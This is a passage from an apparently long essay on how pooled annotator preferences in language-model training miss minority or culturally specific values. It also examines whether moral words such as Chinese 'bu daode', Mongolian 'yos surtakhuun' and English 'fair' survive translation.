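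The Pell Grant case depends on how much something matters to people, which pooled choices record poorly. Suppose the duty mattered so much to group B that its members picked the duty answer every time. With group A still not noticing, the answer's share would rise from 53.8 to 55 per cent and the fitted difference from 0.15 to 0.20, and neither could go higher however strongly group B felt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the problem is general, using a case with only two answers. In one version, switching to the new answer gives half the annotators 3 points and takes 1 point from the other half, so the average rises. In another version, switching gives half of them 1 point and takes 3 points from the rest, so the average falls. If each annotator picks the answer they prefer, the choices split evenly in both versions. An algorithm that uses only the choices must produce the same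 result both times, so it is wrong at least once.

This insensitivity to strong feeling is not always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A community's intense conviction that a daughter must marry the man her father picks is not obviously a reason for a chatbot to tell her so. But a developer that pools anonymous choices cannot find out how strong the conviction was, so it has not weighed the conviction and decided to discount it.

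Fitting group B separately requires enough of its members in the pool and a record of who they are. With a hundred choices from them, the estimate would usually be within about 0.6 of the true value of 2. Even without group labels, a developer can learn something by recording which choices came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that most practical methods can't use anonymous data to recover how far annotators differ, but that pairs of choices by the same person make this possible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices do not reveal how preferences vary across annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT ranked at least four answers at a time, though the researchers then treated each ranking as a set of pairs.

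Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out more exactly what anonymous choices leave open. They assume that an annotator's honest response to a pair may be one answer, the other answer, or neither, and that a forced choice turns "neither" into a coin toss. Three quantities then describe the pool. The average direction of preference, μ, runs from −1, where everyone picks one answer, to 1, where everyone picks the other. Persistent disagreement, τ, measures how much people differ from one another in a lasting way. The last quantity, α, is the share of responses that would honestly be "neither". Anonymous choices determine μ and nothing else. Any values of the other two fit the data equally well so long as

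$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \quad \text{and} \quad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

An even split between two answers could come from people who are all wavering, from two camps that would never change their minds, or from people who all dislike both answers. The first case might call for averaging out the noise, the second for giving different users different answers, and the third for asking again with better options.

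The developer can recover the missing information by changing the task in two ways. It can offer "neither" as an option, which lets it observe α directly. It can also show the same people the same pair twice and compare how often a person contradicts herself with how often two people contradict each other. The difference between these rates is exactly τ/2. Saravanan and colleagues confirm this only on simulated data, and real annotators might remember their earlier choice or pick "neither" to save effort.

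In the school fees example, these changes would help most if group A doesn't notice the duty. Its members could report no preference between the two drafts, and the developer would then know that only group B's choices were informative. The changes would help much less if group A misreads the duty as pressure, because an annotator who misreads it today will probably do so again tomorrow and has no reason to press "neither". In that case, two random annotators disagree about 44 per cent of the time, while one annotator asked twice disagrees with herself about 37 per cent of the time. The gap shows that the disagreement is lasting, but it would be just as wide if group A understood the duty and rejected it.

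Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, has the same limitation. It gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness data, and 77 per cent when it was trained on only the harmlessness data. With both together, the figure fell to 53 per cent. A developer could thus discover that something unrecorded was affecting people's choices, but not whether it was a difference in instructions, values or understanding.

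They also suggest judging an answer by the low end of its spread of scores. Another version of their method, used this way, scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 13 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harm. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data did so on 25 per cent. This caution makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but applying it everywhere could also lower the score of any answer that divides annotators, including one that only a minority of them understand.

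### When there are more than two answers

Once annotators compare several answers to a prompt, fitting a single set of scores amounts to holding an election. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. For K answers, the Borda count of answer a is the average share of annotators who prefer it to each of the others:

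$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b).$$

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the answers with the highest average win rates get the highest scores. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model free to give every answer any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

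According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers over those that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. In the school fees case, that could favour a reply that recommends an honest talk with her brother and a sensible budget. Few annotators in either group would object to that reply, and it would avoid the question of what the user owes.

An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers the developer includes. Suppose that 55 per cent of annotators now prefer the duty answer to the plain one, so it ranks first when those are the only two answers. The developer then adds a clumsier version of the plain answer. Everyone prefers the original to the clumsier version, and the same 55 per cent prefer the duty answer to both. The duty answer's Borda count is still 55 per cent, but the plain answer's is now the average of 45 and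 100, or 72.5 per cent. The plain answer therefore moves into first place, although no annotator has changed her preference between the two.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines an algorithm as robust if adding a near-duplicate answer does not significantly change the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates are common because developers sample candidate answers from a language model, which tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. A view the model often expresses may therefore appear in several of the candidate answers, while a view it rarely expresses appears in one or none.

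Developers could count the choices differently. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives that approximate other voting rules. One of them, the Copeland rule, ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, so the clumsy copy would not harm the duty answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who take a majority vote on each pair before fitting are already using something like it. But this does not help a group as small as group B. If group A misreads the duty as pressure, a majority vote turns the duty answer's 33 per cent into a defeat, and no voting rule can restore a distinction that most voters did not see.

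### How alike the candidate answers are

The premise that annotators choose only among the answers the developer shows them is the hardest to dispute, and it matters more when those answers are more alike. Zhang and colleagues, who studied whether people's preferences vary more than models' answers do, give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, annotators can't show that they prefer it.

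To find out how common this is, the researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. For most prompts, they prepared answers that differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from *traditional* values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to *secular-rational* values. The other runs from *survival* values, such as economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, such as autonomy and participation. These dimensions may not mean the same thing in every country. The polling company YouGov then recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

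Each person saw 20 of the prompts in a local language, with four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers gave a choice 1 point if it expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, half a point if it was balanced, and 0 if it expressed traditional or survival values. They averaged each person's points on each dimension. In every country, the scores spread widely around the middle.

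Next, the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge where the answers fell. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 per cent of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both dimensions. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way, though a little less uniformly, and in Hindi some of them shifted towards traditional and survival values.

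That 41 per cent leaves out every occasion on which someone picked Llama's default answer, which happened 61 per cent of the time in the United States and 35 per cent in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression answer, which would have given that side two of the four candidates. The figure therefore describes people's preferences only when they did not choose the default. The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so an average American would have had only five or six scored choices across both. Someone with no settled preference could look traditional on so little evidence, and some of the spread between people must be noise. When the researchers put the default answers back in, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in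 every country still fell on the survival side.

The differences were also within countries rather than between them. Indian and American respondents had similar distributions of scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the everyday, non-political prompts. The study is therefore good evidence that models' answers suit some people in each country better than others. It is much weaker evidence on whether a whole community elsewhere holds views that Americans lack, because a prompt about a wedding toast, for example, may reveal little about such views. The models tested also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced several times.

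Annotators usually see at most four answers at a time. The finding most relevant to the sceptical argument is that when the researchers sampled four answers from a single model in the ordinary way, only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help. It makes the model's next word less predictable, but differently worded answers can still express the same values.

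### Asking for answers that differ

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling each answer separately. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the request named no particular values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so without this request.

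The researchers then tested whether the wider choice affects training. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing dataset of conversations about values, and paired them with three sets of candidate answers: one from ordinary sampling of Llama 3.3, PRISM's original set from 21 models, and one from Llama 3.3 with the request for diverse values. GPT-4o acted as the annotator throughout, choosing whichever answer better fitted a given value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices by four methods. They measured success by how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's did, so a result of 50 per cent means that training changed nothing.

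For the smaller model, trained by direct preference optimization, the results were as follows.

| Value the annotator looked for | Ordinary sampling, one model | Ordinary sampling, 21 models | Diverse values requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

This experiment isolates the sceptic's premise about which answers annotators see. GPT-4o was told which value to look for and judged the answers on nothing else, so overlooking or misreading the value should have played only a small part. Training on its choices still had little effect when the candidates were too alike, because the answers often did not differ on the value and the researchers broke ties at random. Generating the candidates with 21 models instead of one barely helped, but asking a single model for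 varied answers helped a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these values from ordinary candidate answers. It would be more accurate to say that they barely can, since some results with ordinary sampling were clearly above 50 per cent, though none exceeded 68. Requesting diverse values did not always help. When the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented choices instead of retraining it, it did slightly worse with the diverse set than with PRISM's original answers. GPT-4o was also an imperfect judge, matching the researchers' own labels about 86 per cent of the time for traditional values and 78 per cent for survival values. Because GPT-4o supplied both the choices and the scores, the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer, which people who hold traditional values might not recognize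 as their own.

The team then collected people's choices in a dataset called *Community Alignment*, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers from Llama 3.3. In the first round of a conversation, three were diverse and one was the default, and in later rounds all four were diverse. The team asked annotators to go by their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, whereas OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT specified what annotators should prioritize.

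Several features of the dataset help with the problems that pooling creates. It records which choices came from the same person, and the median annotator made 67 choices, so a developer could fit a group's choices separately. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so the developer can also see where people disagree. For 44 per cent of the comparisons, annotators explained their choice in their own words, which may be the most useful addition for the school-fees case. An annotator who writes that the duty answer "guilt-trips her" and one who writes that "she owes the children nothing" have made the same choice, but their explanations let the developer see that one of them may have misread the answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that a bare choice between two answers loses nuance even when the developer knows who made it, and recommends having annotators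 rate each answer separately. The developer would still need an annotator's explanation to learn how she understood the duty answer, because a rating would show only how bad she found it.

### What requested variety leaves out

English still shaped much of this work. Llama generated the dataset's 1,146 ready-made prompts in English, under instructions to avoid subjects including politics, physical health and human rights. Professional translators then put them into the other languages. For the earlier survey, the researchers had also started in English and dropped a few prompts that did not transfer, such as one about the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Dropping such prompts doesn't add the questions that Hindi speakers ask and English speakers don't. The dataset partly makes up for this because annotators also wrote their own prompts, on subjects such as religion and family. But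 they read their instructions and wrote their explanations in English, so all of them needed some command of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English.

The researchers also chose their value dimensions in advance. They first ran a smaller study, with about 200 people per country, in which participants could write their own answer if none of the prepared ones suited them. Those responses suggested that the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions mattered most, but the researchers had started from a list of four and acknowledge that they may have missed others. The choice of dimensions affects the survey and the training experiment more than the dataset, because the request for diverse values did not mention them. It also affects what counts as success. GPT-4o would presumably label the duty answer "traditional", a category that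 includes national pride and deference to authority, though the user's family may care about neither. A model could therefore become far more traditional by this measure and still be unable to explain what a sister owes.

Zhang and colleagues see their negative result as the stronger one because if ordinary candidate answers miss even two of the broadest differences in values, they will probably miss finer ones too. Answers that cover the broad differences may still miss the finer ones, although the researchers note that the requested answers often varied in ways the two dimensions don't capture.

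A different approach takes the variety from people instead of from the model. *PLURAL* (2026) uses language models to turn individuals' answers to an international values survey into prompts with preferred answers for preference training. The differences between respondents are then real, at least on the topics the survey covers. But the models have to guess from a survey answer about, for example, the importance of family how that person would want a chatbot to reply. They also write everything in English, which is meant to keep differences of language from obscuring differences of value. If a value depends on a word that English lacks, writing in English would remove that value from the data.

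In both approaches, a model writes the answers, so they can vary only in ways the model can produce. Zhang and colleagues compare the annotator to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, and has to choose between an apple and a banana. Asking for more variety helps if the model can produce the missing answer and has merely not been offering it. Their examples suggest how narrow the requested variety can be. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", Llama's four diverse answers offered a distraction, a push to be productive, a reminder to look after oneself and an invitation to enjoy the moment. All four relate the delay only to the user's own well-being or output, and none mentions anyone who might be waiting for the work.

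The same could happen with the school-fees prompt. A model asked for diverse values would probably write one answer that puts the user's savings first and another that puts her family first, and annotators from the family's community could then choose the second. But if the family believes that a sister can never finish paying what she owes, and every family-first answer treats the fees as a debt she can settle, those annotators will be choosing the answer closest to their view. The developer's data will record that they preferred it, but not that it failed to express what they believe.

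## Whether moral words survive translation

The user's relatives could write the missing answer in their own language, and a translator could put it into English for the annotators. Skeptics often say that some moral words have no English equivalent, a claim that can mean several things.

A *lexical gap* is the lack of a single word for an idea. German has *übermorgen* for the day after tomorrow, but everyday English has no single word for it. A *conceptual gap* is the lack of the idea itself, as when someone who has never encountered chess has no concept of castling. An idea is *untranslatable* in the strongest sense if no explanation in the other language could convey it.

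The lack of a word for something doesn't show that speakers lack the concept. English has no common single word for the day after tomorrow, but English speakers make plans for it. Even when people do lack a concept, that doesn't show it is untranslatable, since a chess player can explain castling to a beginner in a minute or two. The same is true of moral words. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye points out in *African Ethics* (2010) that many African languages have no direct equivalent of "ethics" or "morality". Akan speakers who want to say that a man has no morals say that he has no character, which English speakers easily understand.

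The difference matters to a developer because each problem has a different remedy. A translator can fill a lexical gap with a few extra words, but a conceptual gap requires an explanation, which the annotators have to be willing to read. If the family's idea were untranslatable, no English answer could state it, and the developer would need annotators who know the family's language.

Dictionaries can also mislead in the opposite direction, by listing two words as equivalent when their meanings differ. Psychologists have found this with "immoral".

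### "Immoral" and *bu daode*

Chinese dictionaries translate "immoral" as *bu daode*. Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, checked this with 47 bilingual students at a university in Hong Kong. Of the 16 students asked to translate the word, 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 all preferred it to a word meaning "evil".

The researchers then asked about 600 students in five cities to give examples of what a "really immoral" person does. Students in Vancouver and Melbourne wrote in English and most often mentioned stealing and harming others. Students in Shanghai wrote in Chinese and most often mentioned littering and spitting in the street. In Beijing, failing in duties to one's parents was among the most common answers.

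People may simply not think of murder when they hear *bu daode*, so in a second study the researchers put it in front of them. A new group of 480 students sorted 26 acts into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". These are the percentages who chose "immoral" for six of the acts:

| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
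| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Reading someone's diary without permission | 63% | 81% | 83% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |

The other 58 per cent of the Beijing students also called killing wrong but thought *bu daode* was not the best word for it, perhaps because they regard murder as a matter for the law. An English speaker might similarly hesitate to call a massacre "naughty".

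In a third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China also rated how harmful and how uncivilized each act was, on six-point scales. Americans rated the acts they called immoral 1.65 points more harmful than the acts they called merely wrong, and 0.69 points more uncivilized. Chinese participants showed the reverse pattern, rating the acts they called immoral 0.36 points more harmful and 0.84 points more uncivilized. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80 across the 26 acts, but disagreed about which of them to call immoral.

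If *bu daode* were translated as "uncivilized", American readers would probably think of different acts than Chinese speakers do, because the two countries' ratings of incivility had a correlation of only 0.14. The estimate is rough, since it rests on 26 acts, but it suggests that choosing a different English word won't solve the problem.

Students in Hong Kong answered the same Chinese question as students on the mainland, but their examples resembled Melbourne's (a correlation of 0.58) much more than Shanghai's (0.15) or Beijing's (0.22). Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed Chinese and Western heritage. A developer that hires "Chinese-speaking annotators" therefore can't assume they will all understand *daode* the same way.

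Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, accept these findings and conclude that *daode* does not translate "morality", which Buchtel and colleagues had only raised as a possibility. They used *free-listing*, a method from anthropology in which people list whatever they think falls under a word. Killing appeared on 82 per cent of the Americans' lists of immoral acts, but only one of 57 Chinese participants listed it as *bu daode*. Other participants listed acts that were "uncultured" or, in Chinese, *bu wenming*. Seven of the ten most common *bu daode* acts were also among the ten most common *bu wenming* acts, whereas the English top tens for "immoral" and "uncultured" shared only stealing.

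The researchers then looked for a better Chinese match. *Bu lunli*, often translated as "unethical", brought to mind insults, fighting, adultery and neglect of one's parents, and only two of its ten most common acts were also on the American list. *Bu hefa*, "unlawful", had four acts in common with that list, including killing and stealing, but it is a legal term. Together, the Chinese words cover most of what English speakers call immoral, but they divide it into offences against public propriety, particular people and the law.

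That is good evidence of a lexical gap in Chinese, and of one in English, which has no single word for *bu daode*. It is weaker evidence that Chinese speakers lack a concept. Dranseika and colleagues argue that free-listing reveals how people organize their ideas as well as their vocabulary. They also cite another of their studies, *Moralization East and West*, which described particular acts without using either disputed word. Chinese participants in that study were more likely than Americans to treat breaches of convention as moral offences, so they may well not distinguish immorality from rudeness as English speakers do.

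The researchers also borrow an argument from the philosopher Edouard Machery. He reasons that if the division between moral and other norms were basic to human thought, every language would have a word for it, as every language does for good and bad. But it is risky to infer that people lack a concept because their language lacks a word for it. English has no everyday word for the German *übermorgen*, yet English speakers understand "the day after tomorrow". The inference is safer for distinctions that people need to mention every day, but people who can already say "wrong", "rude" and "illegal" may not need another word.

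Annotators may not notice when a moral word changes meaning in translation. If a developer translated InstructGPT's "expresses moral judgment" checkbox into Chinese using *daode*, annotators in Beijing might tick it for an answer about giving up a seat on the bus but not for one about murder, and the resulting data would still look complete.

### A Mongolian word made to order

Before the Soviet period, Mongolian had no term for what Europeans called morality. At the start of that period, Mongolians coined *yos surtakhuun* to translate the idea, which had reached them through Russian, and the term is now in ordinary use. *Yos* covers rules, customs, etiquette and the proper way of doing things, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught".

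Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked 95 people in Mongolia, most of them students, to list acts that were either *yos surtakhuun* or its opposite. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Respect was the most common example of *yos surtakhuun*, listed by 41 per cent, and disrespect was the most common example of its opposite, listed by 33 per cent. Only two people mentioned killing. The lists were short, about three items each, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire, and older herders might answer differently from students in the capital. But these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large contrast with the American lists. Although *yos surtakhuun* was coined as a Mongolian word for "morality", speakers used it for ideas they already had.

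An earlier study, *Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, 2016), shows that this reveals little about what Mongolians condemn. The researchers gave 266 Mongolian students short stories and asked whether the behavior in them was wrong, without mentioning *yos surtakhuun*. They asked students who said yes whether it would still be wrong if an authority they respected said otherwise, and if the person lived in a country where everyone approved. Of the 43 students who read about someone hitting another person, 41 called it wrong, and 34 still did in both cases. All 51 who read about cheating called it wrong, and 40 still did in both cases. Many students were equally firm about breaches of convention, so they didn't separate morals from manners as sharply as some American psychologists would predict. But they didn't need the word "moral" to condemn violence and cheating,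 even if others approved.

Some answers in Berniūnas's free lists are harder to put into English. Sixteen per cent of those asked about the negative side listed being *gai* or *saad* to others, which his assistant translated as being a burden or a nuisance. Mongolians told him that this missed part of the meaning, so he explains that it also includes causing others trouble or even misfortune and bothering them without good reason. He adds that avoiding such behaviour shows respect, and that adults expect children not to pester them with trivial questions. English has no word for this, but a few sentences convey much of it. An annotator who saw only "burden" might think instead of an elderly parent who worries about needing care.

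### "Fair" as a foreign word

Some English moral words are hard to translate. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006) that "fair" is one of them. Other European languages have words for "just", but she finds no native equivalent of "fair" in them, and German speakers borrowed the English word. On her account, calling something unfair appeals to a shared understanding of what people doing something together may do to each other while pursuing their own ends. A child can complain that it's not fair when her brother takes two turns, though she would hardly call him unjust. Wierzbicka therefore objects when English-speaking philosophers and psychologists treat fairness as a universal human concern.

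It is easy to treat an English moral concept as universal. Berniūnas warns researchers against talking about an evolved sense of morality, because "morality" is a culturally biased term, and recommends "fairness" instead. Wierzbicka would say that "fairness" is also specific to English.

Her own method counts against the idea that "fair" is untranslatable. She defines words using about 60 simple ones, such as "good", "bad", "want", "do" and "because", which she believes every language has. If she has defined "fair" correctly in these terms, anyone can read the definition in their own language. She thus argues that some languages lack the word, and perhaps the concept, while offering a way to explain it to their speakers. But a reader could understand every sentence of the definition and still be unsure whether it was unfair to jump a queue for a sick friend. An annotator needs to be able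 to apply the definition to new cases like this one.

Wierzbicka's example also applies to the answers that annotators see. Suppose answer A had advised the user to settle on a "fair" contribution to the school fees. This advice treats the payment as a matter between individuals who each have their own interests to protect, a view the user's family may reject. Annotators comparing the answers in English are unlikely to see "fair" as a local idea, because the word sounds neutral to English speakers.

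### Thinking it through in Akan

In *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu asks African philosophers to practise *conceptual decolonization*. Many of them learned philosophy in English or French and may have absorbed assumptions that belong to those languages. Wiredu advises them to restate a problem in their own language and see whether it changes.

Wiredu's best-known example concerns truth. In Akan, to say that a statement is true is to say that it "is so", and speakers naturally refer to a fact as "what is so". Many European philosophers have held that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. In Akan, this becomes the uninformative claim that something is so if it is so. The translation shows that part of the philosophical problem depends on a particular language. Philosophers then have to decide whether anything is left of the problem,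 on grounds that speakers of both languages can assess. Wiredu does not conclude that Akan speakers lack a concept of truth, since they can tell truths from falsehoods, or that a theory must be empty because it sounds empty in Akan.

Wiredu also points out that an untranslatable expression can still be intelligible. A person has to understand both languages very well to see that no Akan sentence matches an English one, so anyone who reports such a failure shows that one person can understand both ideas.

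The same method works on family duties. English translations use "family" for the Akan *abusua*, but an *abusua* is a group that traces descent through women. A man belongs to his sister's *abusua*, while his children belong to their mother's. If the user were Akan, a relative who reasoned strictly by lineage might expect her to do more for her sister's children than for her brother's. Annotators who read that "family comes first" would understand every word but could still be wrong about which children "family" meant.

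Wiredu is still not a relativist. He argues that people everywhere share some basic concepts, and he infers this from the fact that a baby born into one community can learn the language of any other and that adults communicate across cultures. He also defends one universal moral principle, *sympathetic impartiality*, which requires people to show due concern for the interests of others by imagining themselves in their place. He thinks no society could hold together if its members ignored this principle. Customs about marriage, greetings or inheritance vary, but he doesn't count them as part of morality in the strict sense.

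The Mongolian students' verdicts on hitting and cheating fit this view, but Wiredu's argument from survival doesn't fully support his conclusion. Slave-owning societies lasted for centuries while denying slaves anything like impartial concern, so a society can apparently survive with only enough concern among enough of its members. Even if everyone accepts the principle, they can disagree widely about what concern is "due". The annotator who picks A and the relatives who would pick B could both claim to be giving everyone's interests due concern. The principle gives them a starting point for discussing the school fees but doesn't determine who should pay.

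One could usefully apply Wiredu's method to his own division between morality and custom. The Beijing students who called spitting *bu daode* ignored that division. A Chinese philosopher might ask whether it marks something important about human life or only a habit of English speakers.

### Translation or a second first language

Philosophers disagree about whether explanation can always convey a word's meaning in another language. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody can make sense of a set of concepts wholly beyond translation. Suppose someone claims that a community has concepts that English could never express. To justify this claim, she must know that the community's members are speaking a language and that much of what they say is true. But Davidson thinks we can't understand the idea of truth in a language apart from translation. The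 logician Alfred Tarski had shown that an adequate theory of truth for German must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the quoted German sentence. Without translation, then, the claim that these people speak truly in a language has no clear meaning.

A more modest claim is that only some of a community's concepts resist translation. Davidson replies that interpreters must start by assuming that speakers are mostly right about the world, as the interpreters themselves see it (the *principle of charity*). They can identify a difference only against that background, and even then its nature may be unclear. In his example, a ketch sails by and a friend admires the "handsome yawl". Both kinds of boat have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position,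 or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. His other words and actions may favour one explanation, but Davidson denies that any general rule can settle whether the difference is in beliefs or in concepts.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that people can understand a foreign tradition without being able to translate it. Some communities use their language in ways that depend on shared texts, practices and loyalties, which even a place name can reflect. Irish speakers who call a city Doire Columcille recall its foundation by Saint Columba, while the name Londonderry recalls its settlement by Protestants from Britain. A translator who replaces one name with the other still identifies the city but evokes the other community's account of its history.

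MacIntyre thinks that outsiders can learn such a language only as children do, by taking part in the life that goes with it, until it becomes a *second first language*. Only someone who has learned both languages this way can see which sentences of one have no counterpart in the other. MacIntyre thinks that speakers of modern international languages such as English are especially prone to believe that they can understand anything in translation.

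Davidson had anticipated part of this reply. He remarks that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that the Hopi see the world in a way English cannot match, used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. Likewise, a sentence or two of English can explain the difference between the names of MacIntyre's city. But a reader of that explanation still might not know when using one of the names would offend a neighbour. MacIntyre can accept that English speakers could add enough notes and new terms to their language to express the foreign idea. He argues that readers would then have to learn this extended English, which could take almost as long as learning the other language.

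The two philosophers are closer than they seem, since both allow that an outsider could come to understand the family's idea of what a sister owes. They disagree about whether translation alone is enough. An annotator with two texts on a screen would struggle on either view. Davidson's interpreter lives among speakers, watches what they do, and revises her guesses, but an annotator can do none of this. The principle of charity may even lead the annotator to misread "owes", because she will assume that a sensible writer means a debt that ends once someone pays it.

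MacIntyre's view implies that she couldn't catch this mistake, so the developer would need people at home in both languages to check the translations. The developer would learn more by asking them what each translation leaves out than by asking which is best. The bilingual students in Hong Kong had to name the best Chinese translation of "immoral", so they had little chance to say that nothing quite matched.

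A developer could test how well explanation works by giving English-speaking annotators a careful account of the family's idea, then asking what the family would say about new cases: the brother gambled away his wages, the sister fell ill, or the children have left school and a cousin now needs help. If the annotators' answers matched those of the relatives, the explanation would have worked well enough for this purpose. If the annotators still gave wrong answers after several rounds of correction, that would support MacIntyre's view.

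### Fifty thousand posts in Polish

Tests of machine translation are much larger than anything of this kind, but they measure something else. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, took 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter that trained annotators had labelled using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate them into Polish for about 200 dollars, with instructions to preserve tone, slang and sarcasm.

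Skórski then used a multilingual model to turn each post and its translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated posts score about 0.30. The translations averaged 0.889, and researchers usually regard anything above 0.80 as strong agreement. Claude Sonnet also graded about 200 translations from each of the ten collections of posts and found no problems in 94.6 per cent of them. In one of the errors, a man's neutral phrase about sleeping with a woman became much coarser in Polish, which could well change how readers judged him morally.

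The most informative test used classifiers, programs that predict a post's labels, such as care and authority, from its text. Skórski trained some on the English posts and others on the Polish translations, and scored each by how often it ranked a post with a given label above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. For care in the Reddit posts, the English classifier scored 0.850 and the Polish one 0.843. Across whole collections, most gaps between the English and Polish scores were 0.01 to 0.02. Authority had the largest gaps, 0.016 on Reddit and 0.019 on Twitter, and its gap reached 0.047 in posts about the slogan "All Lives Matter".

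These results suggest that the Polish translations keep almost everything in the English posts that lets a program predict the annotators' labels. A researcher who wants a rough tool for finding talk of loyalty or harm in Polish text therefore has an inexpensive way to start building one. The results are also evidence against the idea that moral language is too subtle for machines to translate at all.

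Skórski acknowledges that the Polish posts inherited their labels from the English ones and that no Polish speakers relabelled them, so the results don't show that Polish readers would apply the same labels. He attributes the larger gap for authority to differences in how Poles express it, rather than to poor translation. But English-language users wrote the posts, about such things as American elections and Hurricane Sandy, so any Polish way of expressing authority in them came from the translator. Without new labels from Polish readers, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

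Nor can the experiment show whether views first stated in Polish would survive a journey into English. Write T for translation from English into Polish and S for translation back. Suppose both are so good that every English post x comes back unchanged:

$$S(T(x)) = x.$$

Two Polish sentences with different meanings could have the same English translation. For example, Polish speakers have to choose between a familiar and a formal way of addressing someone. A translator working from English must pick one for every "you", but translating back into English loses nothing because the English post never made the distinction. When the original text is in Polish, translating either form as a plain "you" loses the distinction. A test that begins with English posts can't detect this kind of loss, however many posts it uses.

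The labels have the same limitation. The Polish word *krzywda* means roughly "an undeserved hurt", and a translator has to choose between words like "harm", "wrong" and "injustice". An annotator using the five foundations would probably put "harm" under care and "injustice" under fairness. She could tick both, but her labels would not record that the Polish writer meant a single concept. If every annotator did this consistently, the classifiers would score very well even though the labels had lost that meaning.

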